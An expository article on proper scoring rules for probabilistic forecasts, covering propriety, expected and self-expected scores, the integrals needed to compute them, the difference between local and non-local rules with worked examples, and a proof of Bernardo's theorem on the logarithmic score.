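# Local and non-local scoring rules for probabilistic forecasts, and the integrals needed to evaluate them

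## Scoring rules, realised scores and expected scores

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probabilistic forecast. It takes the forecaster's stated probabilities and the outcome that occurred, and returns one number. Weather services use scoring rules to compare forecasting systems, statisticians use them to fit and compare models, and forecasting tournaments use them to rank people. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

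A local scoring rule uses only the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A non-local rule also uses the probabilities of outcomes that did not occur, which usually requires a sum or an integral over the whole forecast. How much computation that integral takes depends on which of several quantities "the score" refers to.

### Predictive distributions

A predictive distribution P is the probability distribution a forecaster states for an outcome not yet seen. For rain or no rain, P is a pair of probabilities that add up to 1. A temperature can take any value in a range, so P cannot be given as a list of probabilities. *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) uses the example of the temperature at London Heathrow on a particular day and describes the forecast by a density p(x), a function that is never negative and has a total area of 1 under it.

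Probabilities are areas under a density curve, so the density at a single point is not a probability. Suppose the Heathrow forecast is a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 15°C and standard deviation 2°C. Its density at 15°C is about 0.2 per °C, so the chance of a temperature between 14.95°C and 15.05°C is about 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The chance of exactly 15°C is zero. If the same forecast is expressed in Fahrenheit, the density at that temperature drops to about 0.11 per °F. If the standard deviation were 0.2°C, the density at 15°C would be about 2 per °C, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1.

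The cumulative distribution function F(x) is the probability that the outcome is x or less. It equals the area under the density to the left of x, and it rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. For the Heathrow forecast, F(17) is about 0.84. Unlike the density, F is a probability, so changing the units of the outcome does not alter its value.

Computing a predictive density can require an integral before the forecast is scored. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, writes a fitted model's predictive density as an average over the uncertainty in its parameters, and notes that this average is often difficult to evaluate. In Bayesian statistics, the resulting distribution is called the posterior predictive distribution.

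### Propriety

A scoring rule S assigns a penalty S(P, y) to the forecast P when the outcome is y. For an event that either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), the forecast is a single probability p, and the Brier score is (y − p)².

Take a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 and is free to report any p. Rain brings a penalty of (1 − p)² and a dry day brings p². By the forecaster's own lights the expected penalty is

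0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21,

which is smallest at p = 0.7. Absolute error, |y − p|, looks just as sensible. But its expected value is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, a straight line that keeps falling until p = 1.

| Report p | Expected Brier penalty | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) state that, in general, the best report under absolute error is 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it. This is because absolute error here equals 1 minus the probability given to the outcome that happened, so moving probability to the likelier outcome always lowers the expected penalty. Densities have the same problem. Bröcker and Smith show that a penalty of −p(y) favours a narrow spike where the forecaster's real density is high.

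A rule is proper if stating one's true belief minimises the expected penalty, and strictly proper if no other forecast does. The Brier score is strictly proper. The squared error of the forecast's mean is proper but not strictly proper, because every forecast with the same mean as the true belief has the same expected penalty, even if it differs from that belief in other ways.

Improper rules can look attractive. Lindgren describes an early attempt to improve on squared error by adding the forecast's variance to the penalty. If the outcome has a standard deviation of 2, a forecast with the correct mean and variance has an expected penalty of 4 + 4 = 8, but one with the same mean and zero variance has an expected penalty of only 4.

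Waghmare and Ziegel credit the meteorologist Brier (1950) with first seeking a rule that forecasters could not exploit by being dishonest, and McCarthy (1956) with the first clear statement of propriety. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the general idea to Good (1952) and the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy (1968). The usual argument for propriety is that it encourages honesty, but Bröcker and Smith argue from consistency. Anyone who holds a forecast Q can use it to calculate the expected score of any rival P. Under an improper rule, some rival will have a better expected score than Q, even though the calculation assumes that the outcome comes from Q. This argument needs no "true" distribution and no data, and it also applies to computer models, for which honesty is not an issue.

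Sources use different sign conventions for scores. Gneiting and Raftery treat a score as a reward, and Bayesian writers often call it a utility. Waghmare and Ziegel report that most of the more recent literature uses penalties, though in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) higher scores are still better. Changing the sign turns a reward into a penalty and reverses the inequalities. Multiplying a rule by a positive constant, or adding a term that depends only on y, does not change which forecast scores better. From here on, scores are penalties, so smaller is better.

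### Realised, expected and self-expected scores

A forecast that gives rain a probability of 0.7 has a Brier penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Both are realised scores, S(P, y), which depend only on the forecast P and the outcome y.

The expected score S(P, Q) is the average of S(P, Y) when Y comes from a distribution Q. For a continuous outcome it is the integral ∫S(P, y)q(y)dy, where q is the density of Q. Bröcker and Bach (2025), in *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules*, describe it as the limit of a repeated experiment: draw an outcome from Q, score P against it, and average over many draws. Q might be a rival's forecast or an assumed truth. For the Brier score, with q now the probability of rain under Q,

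S(P, Q) = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

If the chance of rain is really 0.9, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13.

Setting Q equal to P gives the self-expected score S(P, P), which for a forecast of 0.7 is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. It is also called the entropy of the rule, since it grows as the forecast becomes more spread out. It is calculated without data, so it does not measure accuracy by itself. A forecast of 0.99 has a self-expected score of about 0.01 even if the event never happens.

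In the rain example the expected score (0.13) is below the self-expected score (0.21), yet the forecast is wrong. The quantity that measures the error is the divergence,

S(P, Q) − S(Q, Q),

which here is 0.13 − 0.09 = 0.04, or (p − q)². It is the extra penalty for forecasting P when outcomes follow Q. Propriety guarantees that it is never negative. There is no such guarantee if one subtracts S(P, P) by mistake, which in this case would give −0.08. The Brier divergence stays the same when P and Q change places, but that is not true of every rule. The logarithmic score's divergence, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is generally different in the two directions.

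In practice, people mostly report the average of realised scores over many forecasts. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* remarks that averaging a loss over a dataset implicitly uses expected scores. The average estimates an expected score without an integral over possible outcomes, because the observed outcomes serve as the draws. Comparing two forecasters on the same outcomes doesn't require knowing S(Q, Q) either, since that term is the same for both and cancels.

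The average realised score is a noisy estimate of the expected score, and propriety concerns only the expected score. Tsyplakov (2013), in *Evaluation of Probabilistic Forecasts*, simulated a series in which each value depended on the previous two plus random noise, and compared six forecasts of it by their average logarithmic score. The ideal forecast, which used the true equation, came first in 66.5% of runs with 150 observations and in 98.6% of runs with 1,500. Scoring a model on the data used to fit it also biases the estimate. In a simulation by Lindgren, a model fitted to 20 observations had a lower mean squared error on those observations than the true model did, 1.216 against 1.430. On 2,000 fresh observations, the true model had the lower error, 6.684 against 6.990.

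### When an expected score is needed

Someone who must choose before the outcomes are known cannot use realised scores. Tsyplakov sets out the simplest case, in which a user with a forecast F picks the action with the highest expected utility under F. Scoring each forecast by the utility of the action it leads to gives a proper rule, because a user whose forecast is Q picks the action with the highest expected utility under Q. Choosing among forecasts or models in advance works the same way, with a trusted distribution in place of the unknown Q, so the choice is only as good as that distribution.

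Designing an experiment also requires expected scores. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of an experiment as the expected improvement in score from the forecast made before the data to the best forecast made after. For example, suppose an experimenter using the Brier score gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.7 and can run a test that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the hypothesis is true. The self-expected score before the test is 0.21. The test comes back positive with probability 0.62, which raises the belief to about 0.90, and negative with probability 0.38, which lowers it to about 0.37. The self-expected scores of those two beliefs are 0.087 and 0.233, and their weighted average is 0.143, so the expected improvement from the test is about 0.067. With the logarithmic score, the same calculation gives the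 expected information gain, the standard objective in the field. Abdulsamad and colleagues warn that when the model is wrong, this calculation may favour designs that look informative but turn out not to be.

Self-expected scores have a use after the outcomes are in, too. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of 0.7 happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Tsyplakov shows that the long-run average score of a calibrated forecast equals its average self-expected score, so a gap between the two is evidence of miscalibration. Spiegelhalter's z statistic is a test of this kind for the Brier score. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives it as

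z = Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ) / √(Σ(1 − 2pᵢ)²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).

Because each yᵢ is 0 or 1, the numerator equals Σ[(yᵢ − pᵢ)² − pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)], the realised penalties minus the self-expected ones. Suppose a forecaster says 0.7 on 100 occasions and the event happens 60 times. The average penalty is 0.25, whereas the forecasts implied 0.21. The numerator is 4 and the denominator is about 1.83, so z is about 2.2, which exceeds the conventional 5% threshold of 1.96. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026) lists this test among the most widely used formal calibration tests in machine learning and clinical prediction. The test cannot detect miscalibration in forecasts of 0.5, because their penalty is 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

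Bröcker and Bach apply a related comparison to seasonal forecasts of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pattern of air pressure that shapes European winters. They score each forecast against synthetic outcomes drawn from the forecast itself to measure the skill it implies, then compare this with the skill it could achieve against real outcomes after recalibration. Earlier work had found that these forecasts predicted the real atmosphere better than their own simulations. Bröcker and Bach's statistics gave less clear evidence of this anomaly.

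### Computing the integrals

An expected score is a sum of two terms when there are two possible outcomes, and an integral when the outcome is continuous. The integral often has no exact formula, but we can approximate it on a grid by evaluating the integrand at evenly spaced points, multiplying each value by the spacing, and adding the results. This works well for a single variable, but with three variables, a grid with 100 points along each requires a million evaluations.

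Monte Carlo integration uses random draws in place of the grid. It estimates S(P, Q) by drawing N outcomes from Q, scoring P against each, and averaging the scores. The typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For a forecast of 0.7 scored against its own distribution, the Brier penalty has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the typical error is about 0.018 with 100 draws and 0.0018 with 10,000.

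Two integrals are nested if the function being averaged in the outer one contains an inner one that must be recomputed at each outer point. With K outer points and M inner points, this takes K × M evaluations. *Proper posterior prediction scores*, part of the documentation for the R package inlabru, gives an example that scores forecasts of counts with the continuous ranked probability score, a non-local rule that uses the whole of F. The outer step sums over possible counts, from zero up to the largest observed count plus four times its square root. The inner step estimates F at each of those counts by averaging over 2,000 draws of the model's parameters. If the largest observed count is 100, the outer sum has 141 points, and each observation scored requires 282,000 evaluations.

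Nesting also makes accuracy improve more slowly as draws are added. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) proves that with T draws in total, the mean squared error of ordinary Monte Carlo shrinks like 1/T, while that of a nested estimate shrinks like 1/T^(2/3) when the function joining the two levels is smooth. If the function is only continuous with bounded slope, the bound weakens to 1/√T. Ignoring constants, a million draws give a mean squared error of order one in a million in the ordinary case and one in ten thousand in the smooth nested case. The nested estimate is also generally biased. For example, if the outer step squares an inner average, the result is too large on average by the variance of that inner average. Adding outer points leaves this bias unchanged, so reducing it requires more inner draws.

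Some integrals look nested but are not. Rainforth and colleagues point out that if the outer function is linear in the inner average, the two levels reduce to a single integral, and one inner draw for each outer draw is enough. If the inner integral has the same value at every outer point, a program can compute it once and store it, using K + M evaluations in total.

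## What makes a scoring rule local or non-local

A scoring rule is strictly local if the penalty S(P, y) depends only on the outcome y and on p(y), the probability or density that the forecast gave to y. In symbols, there is a function s such that

S(P, y) = s(y, p(y)) for every forecast P and every outcome y.

A strictly local scoring rule gives equal penalties to any two forecasts that assign the same probability or density to the observed outcome, however much they differ elsewhere. If a rule penalizes even one such pair unequally, it is non-local. As *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) explains, a local rule gives no credit for the shape of the forecast.

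The definition allows the formula to depend on y directly as well as through p(y), so y² − log p(y) is strictly local. Strict locality does not imply propriety, since −p(y) is strictly local and improper. Bernardo proved in 1979 that, with more than two possible outcomes, the logarithmic score is essentially the only rule that is both strictly local and proper. Some authors, such as Ehm and Gneiting (2011), use "local" more loosely for any rule that depends on the density only in an infinitesimal neighbourhood of y. This includes rules that use the density's derivatives, which makes them local but not strictly local.

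Non-local rules don't always involve a sum or an integral. For example, Gneiting and Raftery list the zero-one score, which gives a penalty of 0 if the forecast's most probable category occurs and 1 if another one does. Suppose the first of three categories occurs. The forecast (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) gets a penalty of 0 and (0.4, 0.6, 0) gets a penalty of 1, though both gave the first category a probability of 0.4. Computing the score only requires finding the most probable category, but that depends on the probabilities of categories that did not occur.

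### Formulas of the standard rules

The table gives the standard rules as penalties. Most of the formulas follow Waghmare and Ziegel. The ranked probability score comes from *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the Python package scoringrules. For categories, the integrals of p(x)² become sums. In the table, 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise, and Fⱼ is the total probability of categories 1 to j. E is an average, and X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast.

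| Rule | Penalty S(P, y) | What it uses away from y |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −log p(y) | Nothing |
| Quadratic | ∫p(x)²dx − 2p(y) | ∫p(x)²dx |
| Spherical | −p(y) / √(∫p(x)²dx) | ∫p(x)²dx |
| Ranked probability | Σⱼ(Fⱼ − 1{y ≤ j})² | Every cumulative probability Fⱼ |
| CRPS | ∫(F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})²dx | F(x) at every x |
| Energy | E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖ | The whole of P, in both averages |

In the quadratic score, −2p(y) alone would give forecasters an incentive to report a spike, and the integral removes it. Suppose a forecaster believes the earlier Heathrow forecast, with mean 15°C and standard deviation 2°C, but reports a standard deviation of 1°C. The expected value of −2p(y) improves from −0.282 to −0.357, but ∫p(x)²dx doubles from 0.141 to 0.282, so the total worsens from −0.141 to −0.075. The spherical score makes the same kind of correction by division.

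The quadratic score therefore splits into a term for the outcome and a term for the forecast as a whole, and the second term is the same whatever happens. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper local scoring rules*, describe a large family of proper rules with this structure, the separable Bregman scores. Each member comes from a concave function φ, and its penalty is

φ′(p(y)) + ∫[φ(p(x)) − p(x)φ′(p(x))]dx.

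Choosing φ(u) = −u² gives the quadratic score. With φ(u) = −u log u, the bracket reduces to p(x), which integrates to 1 for every forecast, so the whole-forecast term is constant and the result is the logarithmic score.

The CRPS has no separate term in p(y). It compares the cumulative distribution function with a step at y, so it depends on how much probability lies on each side of every threshold. It can also be written as

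CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|.

The first average is the mean distance between the forecast's draws and the outcome. The second is the mean distance between two draws, so subtracting half of it offsets some of the penalty for an uncertain forecast. If the forecast puts all its probability on one value, the second average is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error. The energy score extends the formula to outcomes with several components, such as temperatures at several stations, by replacing absolute differences with straight-line distances. Gneiting and Raftery define a more general version that raises each distance to a power between 0 and 2.

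Suppose the temperature at Heathrow turns out to be 17°C. The original forecast has a density of 0.121 per °C at 17°C. A normal forecast with mean 17°C and standard deviation 3.3°C has the same density there, because it is better centred but more spread out.

| Rule | Mean 15°C, s.d. 2°C | Mean 17°C, s.d. 3.3°C |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 2.11 | 2.11 |
| Quadratic | −0.101 | −0.156 |
| Spherical | −0.322 | −0.414 |
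| CRPS | 1.20 | 0.77 |

All three non-local rules favour the wider forecast, but for different reasons. The quadratic and spherical scores favour it because its density is less concentrated. They would give the same result for a forecast with a standard deviation of 3.3°C centred on 13°C if the outcome were 13°C, or for any other density with the same p(y) and ∫p(x)²dx. The CRPS, by contrast, accounts for where the probability lies on the temperature scale.

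### Three forecasts that agree on the outcome

A smaller example separates these two influences. A river gauge reads low, medium or high, and the river turns out to be low. Three forecasters each gave "low" a probability of 0.5 but divided the other 0.5 differently between medium and high.

| Forecast (low, medium, high) | Logarithmic | Brier | Ranked probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.693 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
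| B = (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.693 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| C = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.693 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |

The logarithmic score is −log 0.5 in every row. The Brier score adds up the squared error in each category, so forecast A has a penalty of 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.42. Forecast B contains the same numbers in another order, so its penalty is the same. Forecast C has a lower penalty because two probabilities that add up to 0.5 have the smallest sum of squares when both are 0.25.

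The ranked probability score uses cumulative probabilities. For forecast A these are 0.5, 0.9 and 1, and because the river was low, the target is 1 at every level. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences, 0.5² + 0.1² + 0² = 0.26. Forecast B has a cumulative probability of only 0.6 at the medium level, so 0.4² replaces 0.1² and the penalty is 0.41. The distance form of the CRPS gives the same penalties if the levels are numbered 1, 2 and 3. The average distance from the outcome is 0.6 for A and 0.9 for B, and half the average distance between two draws from the forecast is 0.34 for A and 0.49 for B. Subtracting the second quantity from the first gives 0.26 for A and 0.41 for B.

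Non-local rules can therefore disagree about which forecast is best, even when every forecaster gave the outcome the same probability. Under the Brier score, C scores best and A and B tie, while under the ranked probability score, A scores best and B scores worst. The rankings differ because the Brier score depends on how unevenly the remaining probability is spread, while the ranked probability score depends on how far that probability lies from the outcome.

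The terminology can obscure this difference. scoringrules reports that non-local rules are often called distance-sensitive, but that term is wrong for the Brier score. In scoringrules' own example, the third of three categories occurs, and the forecasts (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both have a Brier penalty of 2, although the second put its probability closer to the outcome. The ranked probability score gives them 2 and 1. de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2023), in *Localising Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, reserve "distance-sensitive" for rules such as the CRPS and energy scores. They call the logarithmic, quadratic and spherical scores "semi-local", meaning that each uses the density at y and, in some cases, one overall measure of the density's size. Only the logarithmic score in that group is local by the strict definition.

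### Two outcomes

If there are only two possible outcomes, every scoring rule is strictly local. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7 must give a dry day 0.3, so p(y) determines the rest of the forecast. The Brier penalty (y − p)² can be rewritten as (1 − p(y))², and the spherical penalty as −p(y)/√(p(y)² + (1 − p(y))²). Both are also strictly proper, which is why *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2012) states the uniqueness of the logarithmic score only for more than two outcomes. On yes-or-no questions, the Brier score used by Good Judgment Open and the logarithmic score used by Metaculus are therefore both strictly local.

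Adding up local scores can produce a non-local one. With three or more categories, the Brier score is a sum of two-outcome Brier scores, one for each question "did category i occur?" Each term is local because it uses only the probability given to the correct answer to its question. But the terms for categories that did not occur depend on the probabilities of those categories, so the sum is non-local as a score for the whole forecast. The CRPS is non-local for the same reason, with the question "was the outcome at most x?" asked at every threshold x.

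The same construction turns the logarithmic score into a non-local rule. The ranked logarithmic score, also described in scoringrules, applies the two-outcome logarithmic score to each cumulative probability and adds the results. In the river example, the penalties are 0.80 for A, 1.20 for B and 0.98 for C, which is the same order as under the ranked probability score.

Locality can also depend on which forecasts are allowed. The Dawid–Sebastiani score uses only the forecast's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

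(y − μ)²/σ² + 2 log σ.

For normal forecasts, the Dawid–Sebastiani score equals −2 log p(y) minus a constant, so it is strictly local if every forecaster must submit a normal distribution. If other shapes are allowed, the score is non-local, because two forecasts with the same density at y can have different means or variances and therefore receive different scores.

### What counts as the density at y

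For categories, p(y) is a probability, so the forecast distribution determines its value. A density, however, can be changed at a single point without changing any area under the curve, and so without changing the distribution. If we redefined the Heathrow density to be 1,000 at exactly 17°C and kept it the same everywhere else, all the forecast's probabilities would stay the same, but its logarithmic penalty at 17°C would fall from 2.11 to −6.91. Parry and colleagues warn that anyone who works with densities must either choose a preferred version of the density or check that such changes do not affect the answer.

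Gneiting and Raftery follow Bernardo in choosing the version of the density by a limit. They divide the probability of a small interval centred on y by the interval's length, and let the length shrink to zero. The Heathrow forecast gives a probability of about 0.0121 to the interval from 16.95°C to 17.05°C. Dividing by 0.1 gives 0.121, and the added spike has no effect because a single point contributes no area. Where the density jumps, the limit is midway between the values on either side. For a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, this gives a density of 0.5 at either end. The quadratic and spherical scores also contain p(y) and need the same convention, but the CRPS doesn't because it uses F.

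Rounded data create a related problem that the limit does not solve. If a thermometer reports tenths of a degree, a forecaster can take the probability of each 0.1°C interval and concentrate it in a spike 0.001°C wide around the value the thermometer would report. The density at every reportable value rises a hundredfold, and the logarithmic penalty falls by log 100, about 4.6, although the forecaster has learned nothing about the weather. The spikes change the distribution, but they move probability by at most 0.05°C, so the CRPS hardly changes. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in the 2005 Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge. They propose either treating the reportable values as the only possible outcomes, which turns densities back into probabilities, or using a score based on F.

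Some forecasts have no ordinary density. For example, a rainfall forecast may give a probability of 0.6 to exactly zero and spread the rest over positive amounts. A local score can still handle this by using the probability if the day is dry and the density if it is wet. Gneiting and Raftery find it more compelling to define the score through the cumulative distribution function F, which covers both cases with one formula.

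Strict locality also doesn't guarantee that p(y) is easy to obtain. If a forecaster gives three categories the relative weights 5, 4 and 1, the probability of the first is 5/10 = 0.5. If the weights were 5, 10 and 5, it would be 5/20 = 0.25, although the first weight is the same. As Dawid and colleagues point out, the logarithmic score is local in the probabilities but not in the unscaled weights, because converting a weight into a probability requires the sum of all the weights.

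### Other meanings of "local"

In finance and meteorology, "localising" a scoring rule usually means focusing it on a region of outcomes, such as large losses for a bank. The user chooses a weight function w that is positive in the region and zero outside it. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) calls a rule localising if it depends on the forecast's density only where w is positive. Such a rule cannot be strictly proper if the region leaves out some outcomes, because two forecasts that agree inside the region and differ outside it get the same score. The strongest property it can have is strict local propriety, which means that only forecasts matching the true density inside the region get the best expected score.

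Several obvious ways to localise a rule fall short of this. Multiplying the logarithmic score by the weight is improper, as de Punder and colleagues explain, because it favours forecasts that put more probability in the region, regardless of the true distribution. Scoring the forecast's conditional distribution, given that the outcome falls in the region, is proper but ignores the probability that the forecast gives the region. Their example uses two Laplace distributions, which have a sharp peak and exponential tails, with peaks at −1 and 1 and a region of interest below −2. The tails have the same shape there, so the two forecasts always tie, even though one gives the region a probability of about 0.18 and the other about 0.025. Adding a strictly proper score for whether the outcome falls in the region removes the tie.

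De Punder and colleagues propose censoring, which keeps the forecast unchanged inside the region and merges everything outside it into a single outcome. With the logarithmic score, the penalty is −log p(y) if the outcome y falls inside the region, and minus the logarithm of the total outside probability if it doesn't. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) uses the same construction for medical follow-up that stops at a time c, keeping the forecast up to c and merging all later times into one outcome.

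Strictly local and localised are therefore different properties. The ordinary logarithmic score is strictly local but not localised to a tail, since it uses the density at y wherever y falls. Its censored version is localised to the tail but not strictly local in the original density, because when y falls outside the tail, the score depends on the total probability outside the tail. One can also censor the CRPS, which is already non-local.

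A rule can look localised but still depend on the forecast outside the region it targets. The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies the squared gap inside the integral by w(x). If w is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, the score depends only on the upper tail. If w is 1 only on an interval, however, F(x) inside the interval includes all the probability below the interval, so the score also depends on how much probability lies on each side, as *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) notes. In an example constructed by De Punder and colleagues, a forecast that matched the true density exactly between −1 and 1 had a worse expected score than one that did not, because the second was a good fit outside the interval.

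Local scale invariance is a different property from locality. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, use "local" to refer to small errors in a forecast's centre and spread. A rule is locally scale invariant if a small error, measured in standard deviations of the outcome, adds the same expected penalty however variable the outcome is. Suppose outcomes are normal and the forecast has the right standard deviation, but its mean is off by half a standard deviation. Under the logarithmic score, the expected extra penalty is 0.125 for any standard deviation. Under the CRPS, it is 0.070 if the standard deviation is 1 and 0.0070 if it is 0.1, so an average CRPS gives more weight to the outcomes that are hardest to predict.

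The logarithmic score is both strictly local and locally scale invariant, but a score can have one property without the other. Bolin and Wallin's scaled CRPS divides the average distance E|X − y| by E|X − X′| and adds half the logarithm of E|X − X′|. It is locally scale invariant but not local, because both averages use the whole forecast. The Hyvärinen score uses only the density and its derivatives at y, so it is local in the looser sense, but it is not locally scale invariant. In the same example, its extra penalty is 0.125 for a standard deviation of 1 and 12.5 for a standard deviation of 0.1.

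## Bernardo's theorem that only the logarithmic score is strictly local and proper

Bernardo's *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979) starts from a problem in planning experiments. The standard advice is to assign a utility to every possible result, assess the probabilities, and choose the experiment with the highest expected utility, but a scientist usually has no clear idea what the results will be worth. For experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision, Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) had proposed a criterion based on the information an experiment provides, measured using Claude Shannon's work on communication. Bernardo showed that choosing the experiment with the most expected information is a special case of maximising expected utility, and the uniqueness of the logarithmic score is a step in his argument.

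Bernardo treats the scientist's final report as the decision. A blog post that shares the paper's title, *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, illustrates this with a trial of a new diabetes drug. The scientist must choose which doses to test, and wants to learn an unknown quantity θ, such as the dose that produces half the maximum effect. After the trial, the scientist reports a probability distribution for θ with density p, and receives a utility u(p, θ) that depends on the report and the true value. This utility is a scoring rule with the sign reversed, so the penalty is −u(p, θ).

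The theorem has three premises: the utility is strictly proper, it is strictly local, and it is smooth, meaning that it has a slope as p(θ) varies. The conclusion is that

u(p, θ) = A log p(θ) + B(θ),

where A is a positive constant and B is any function of the true value alone. In terms of penalties, the rule is A times the logarithmic score, minus B(θ).

As with any scoring rule, the multiplier A and the added term B don't affect which report is best. Changing the base of the logarithm changes A, and changing the units of the outcome changes B. Converting the Heathrow forecasts to Fahrenheit divides every density by 1.8, which raises every logarithmic penalty by log 1.8, about 0.59.

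### Proof for three or more outcomes

Suppose a river gauge reads low, medium or high, and a forecaster believes that the probabilities are q₁, q₂ and q₃. The forecaster reports p₁, p₂ and p₃, and the penalty is s(pᵢ) if category i occurs. The expected penalty is

q₁s(p₁) + q₂s(p₂) + q₃s(p₃), where p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1.

Now move a small amount ε of reported probability from "medium" to "low". The expected penalty changes by about ε[q₁s′(p₁) − q₂s′(p₂)], where s′ is the slope of s. At a minimum the bracket must be zero, since otherwise a small move in one direction or the other would lower the expected penalty. The same goes for every pair of categories, so qᵢs′(pᵢ) has the same value in all three. (In the usual calculus treatment, this value is the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1.) Propriety requires the minimum to be at p = q, which gives

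q₁s′(q₁) = q₂s′(q₂) = q₃s′(q₃).

This equation must hold for every possible belief. Take any two positive numbers x and y that add up to less than 1. Some forecaster could give x to "low", y to "medium" and the remainder to "high", so x s′(x) = y s′(y). If y is 0.1, then x can be anything below 0.9, and x s′(x) has the same value throughout that range. Choosing a smaller y extends the range as close to 1 as we like. So x s′(x) is a constant, which we can call −A. Then s′(x) = −A/x, and integrating gives

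s(x) = −A log x + constant.

The table applies the condition to three strictly local penalties, for a forecaster who believes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

| Penalty s(x) | x s′(x) at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Report with the lowest expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| −log x | −1, −1, −1 | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
| (1 − x)² | −0.50, −0.42, −0.32 | (0.613, 0.355, 0.032) |
| −x | −0.5, −0.3, −0.2 | (1, 0, 0) |

The second row is the penalty that the Brier score uses for yes-or-no events. With three categories, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.400, and the exaggerated report in the table lowers it to 0.387. The full Brier score removes the incentive to exaggerate, but it has to be non-local to do so.

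So far the proof has shown only that no other rule can work, because the slope condition holds at a maximum as well as at a minimum. To check that the logarithmic score does work, subtract the expected penalty of an honest report from that of any other report p. The difference is

A Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ).

For any positive t, log t is at most t − 1, with equality only when t = 1, so Σ qᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) is at most Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ), which is zero. The sum in the difference, Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ), is therefore positive unless p = q. An honest report is thus the unique best one exactly when A is positive, although the blog post *Expected Information as Expected Utility* describes A as arbitrary. If A were zero, the penalty would not depend on the report, and if A were negative, the forecaster would gain by giving a possible outcome a probability close to zero.

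If the penalty function can differ between categories, the same steps give x s₁′(x) = y s₂′(y). The functions must then share one value of A and can differ only in their added constants, which correspond to B(θ) in Bernardo's formula.

### Where the proof fails with two outcomes

The proof used a third category to let x and y vary separately. With only rain and no rain, a belief that gives x to rain must give 1 − x to a dry day, and the slope condition becomes

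x s′(x) = (1 − x) s′(1 − x).

This links 0.2 with 0.8 and 0.3 with 0.7, but says nothing about how 0.2 compares with 0.3. Many functions satisfy it. Let g be any continuous negative function that is symmetric about one half, so that g(x) = g(1 − x), and define s by s′(x) = g(x)/x. For a forecaster who believes q and reports p, the slope of the expected penalty is then

g(p)(q − p) / (p(1 − p)),

which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The minimum is at p = q, so each such g yields a strictly proper rule. Setting g(x) = −1 gives the logarithmic score, and g(x) = −2x(1 − x) gives the Brier score.

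With two outcomes, a strictly proper penalty can have jumps. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* (2019) gives an example that adds an extra penalty to the Brier score. The extra penalty is 3 if the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability below one third, 1 if the probability was between one third and two thirds, and 0 if it was higher. A forecaster who believes 0.5 and reports it gets an extra penalty of 1. Reporting 0.7 would give 0 or 3 with equal probability, an average of 1.5. Honest reporting also minimises the average extra penalty for every other belief, and the Brier score makes it the unique best report.

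### Continuous outcomes

For a continuous θ, the expected penalty is the integral ∫q(θ)s(θ, p(θ))dθ, and the constraint is that the area under p equals 1. Parry and colleagues use the calculus of variations. They change the whole density slightly, keep its area at 1 with a Lagrange multiplier, and require that the expected penalty not change to first order when the report is honest. For a strictly local rule, q(θ) multiplied by the slope of s at q(θ) must then have the same value at every θ.

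The remaining step is easier than for categories, because a density can take any two positive values at two different points if its peaks are narrow enough, whereas two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. The product must therefore equal the same constant, −A, at every point and for every value of the density. Integrating gives −A log p(θ) plus a function of θ.

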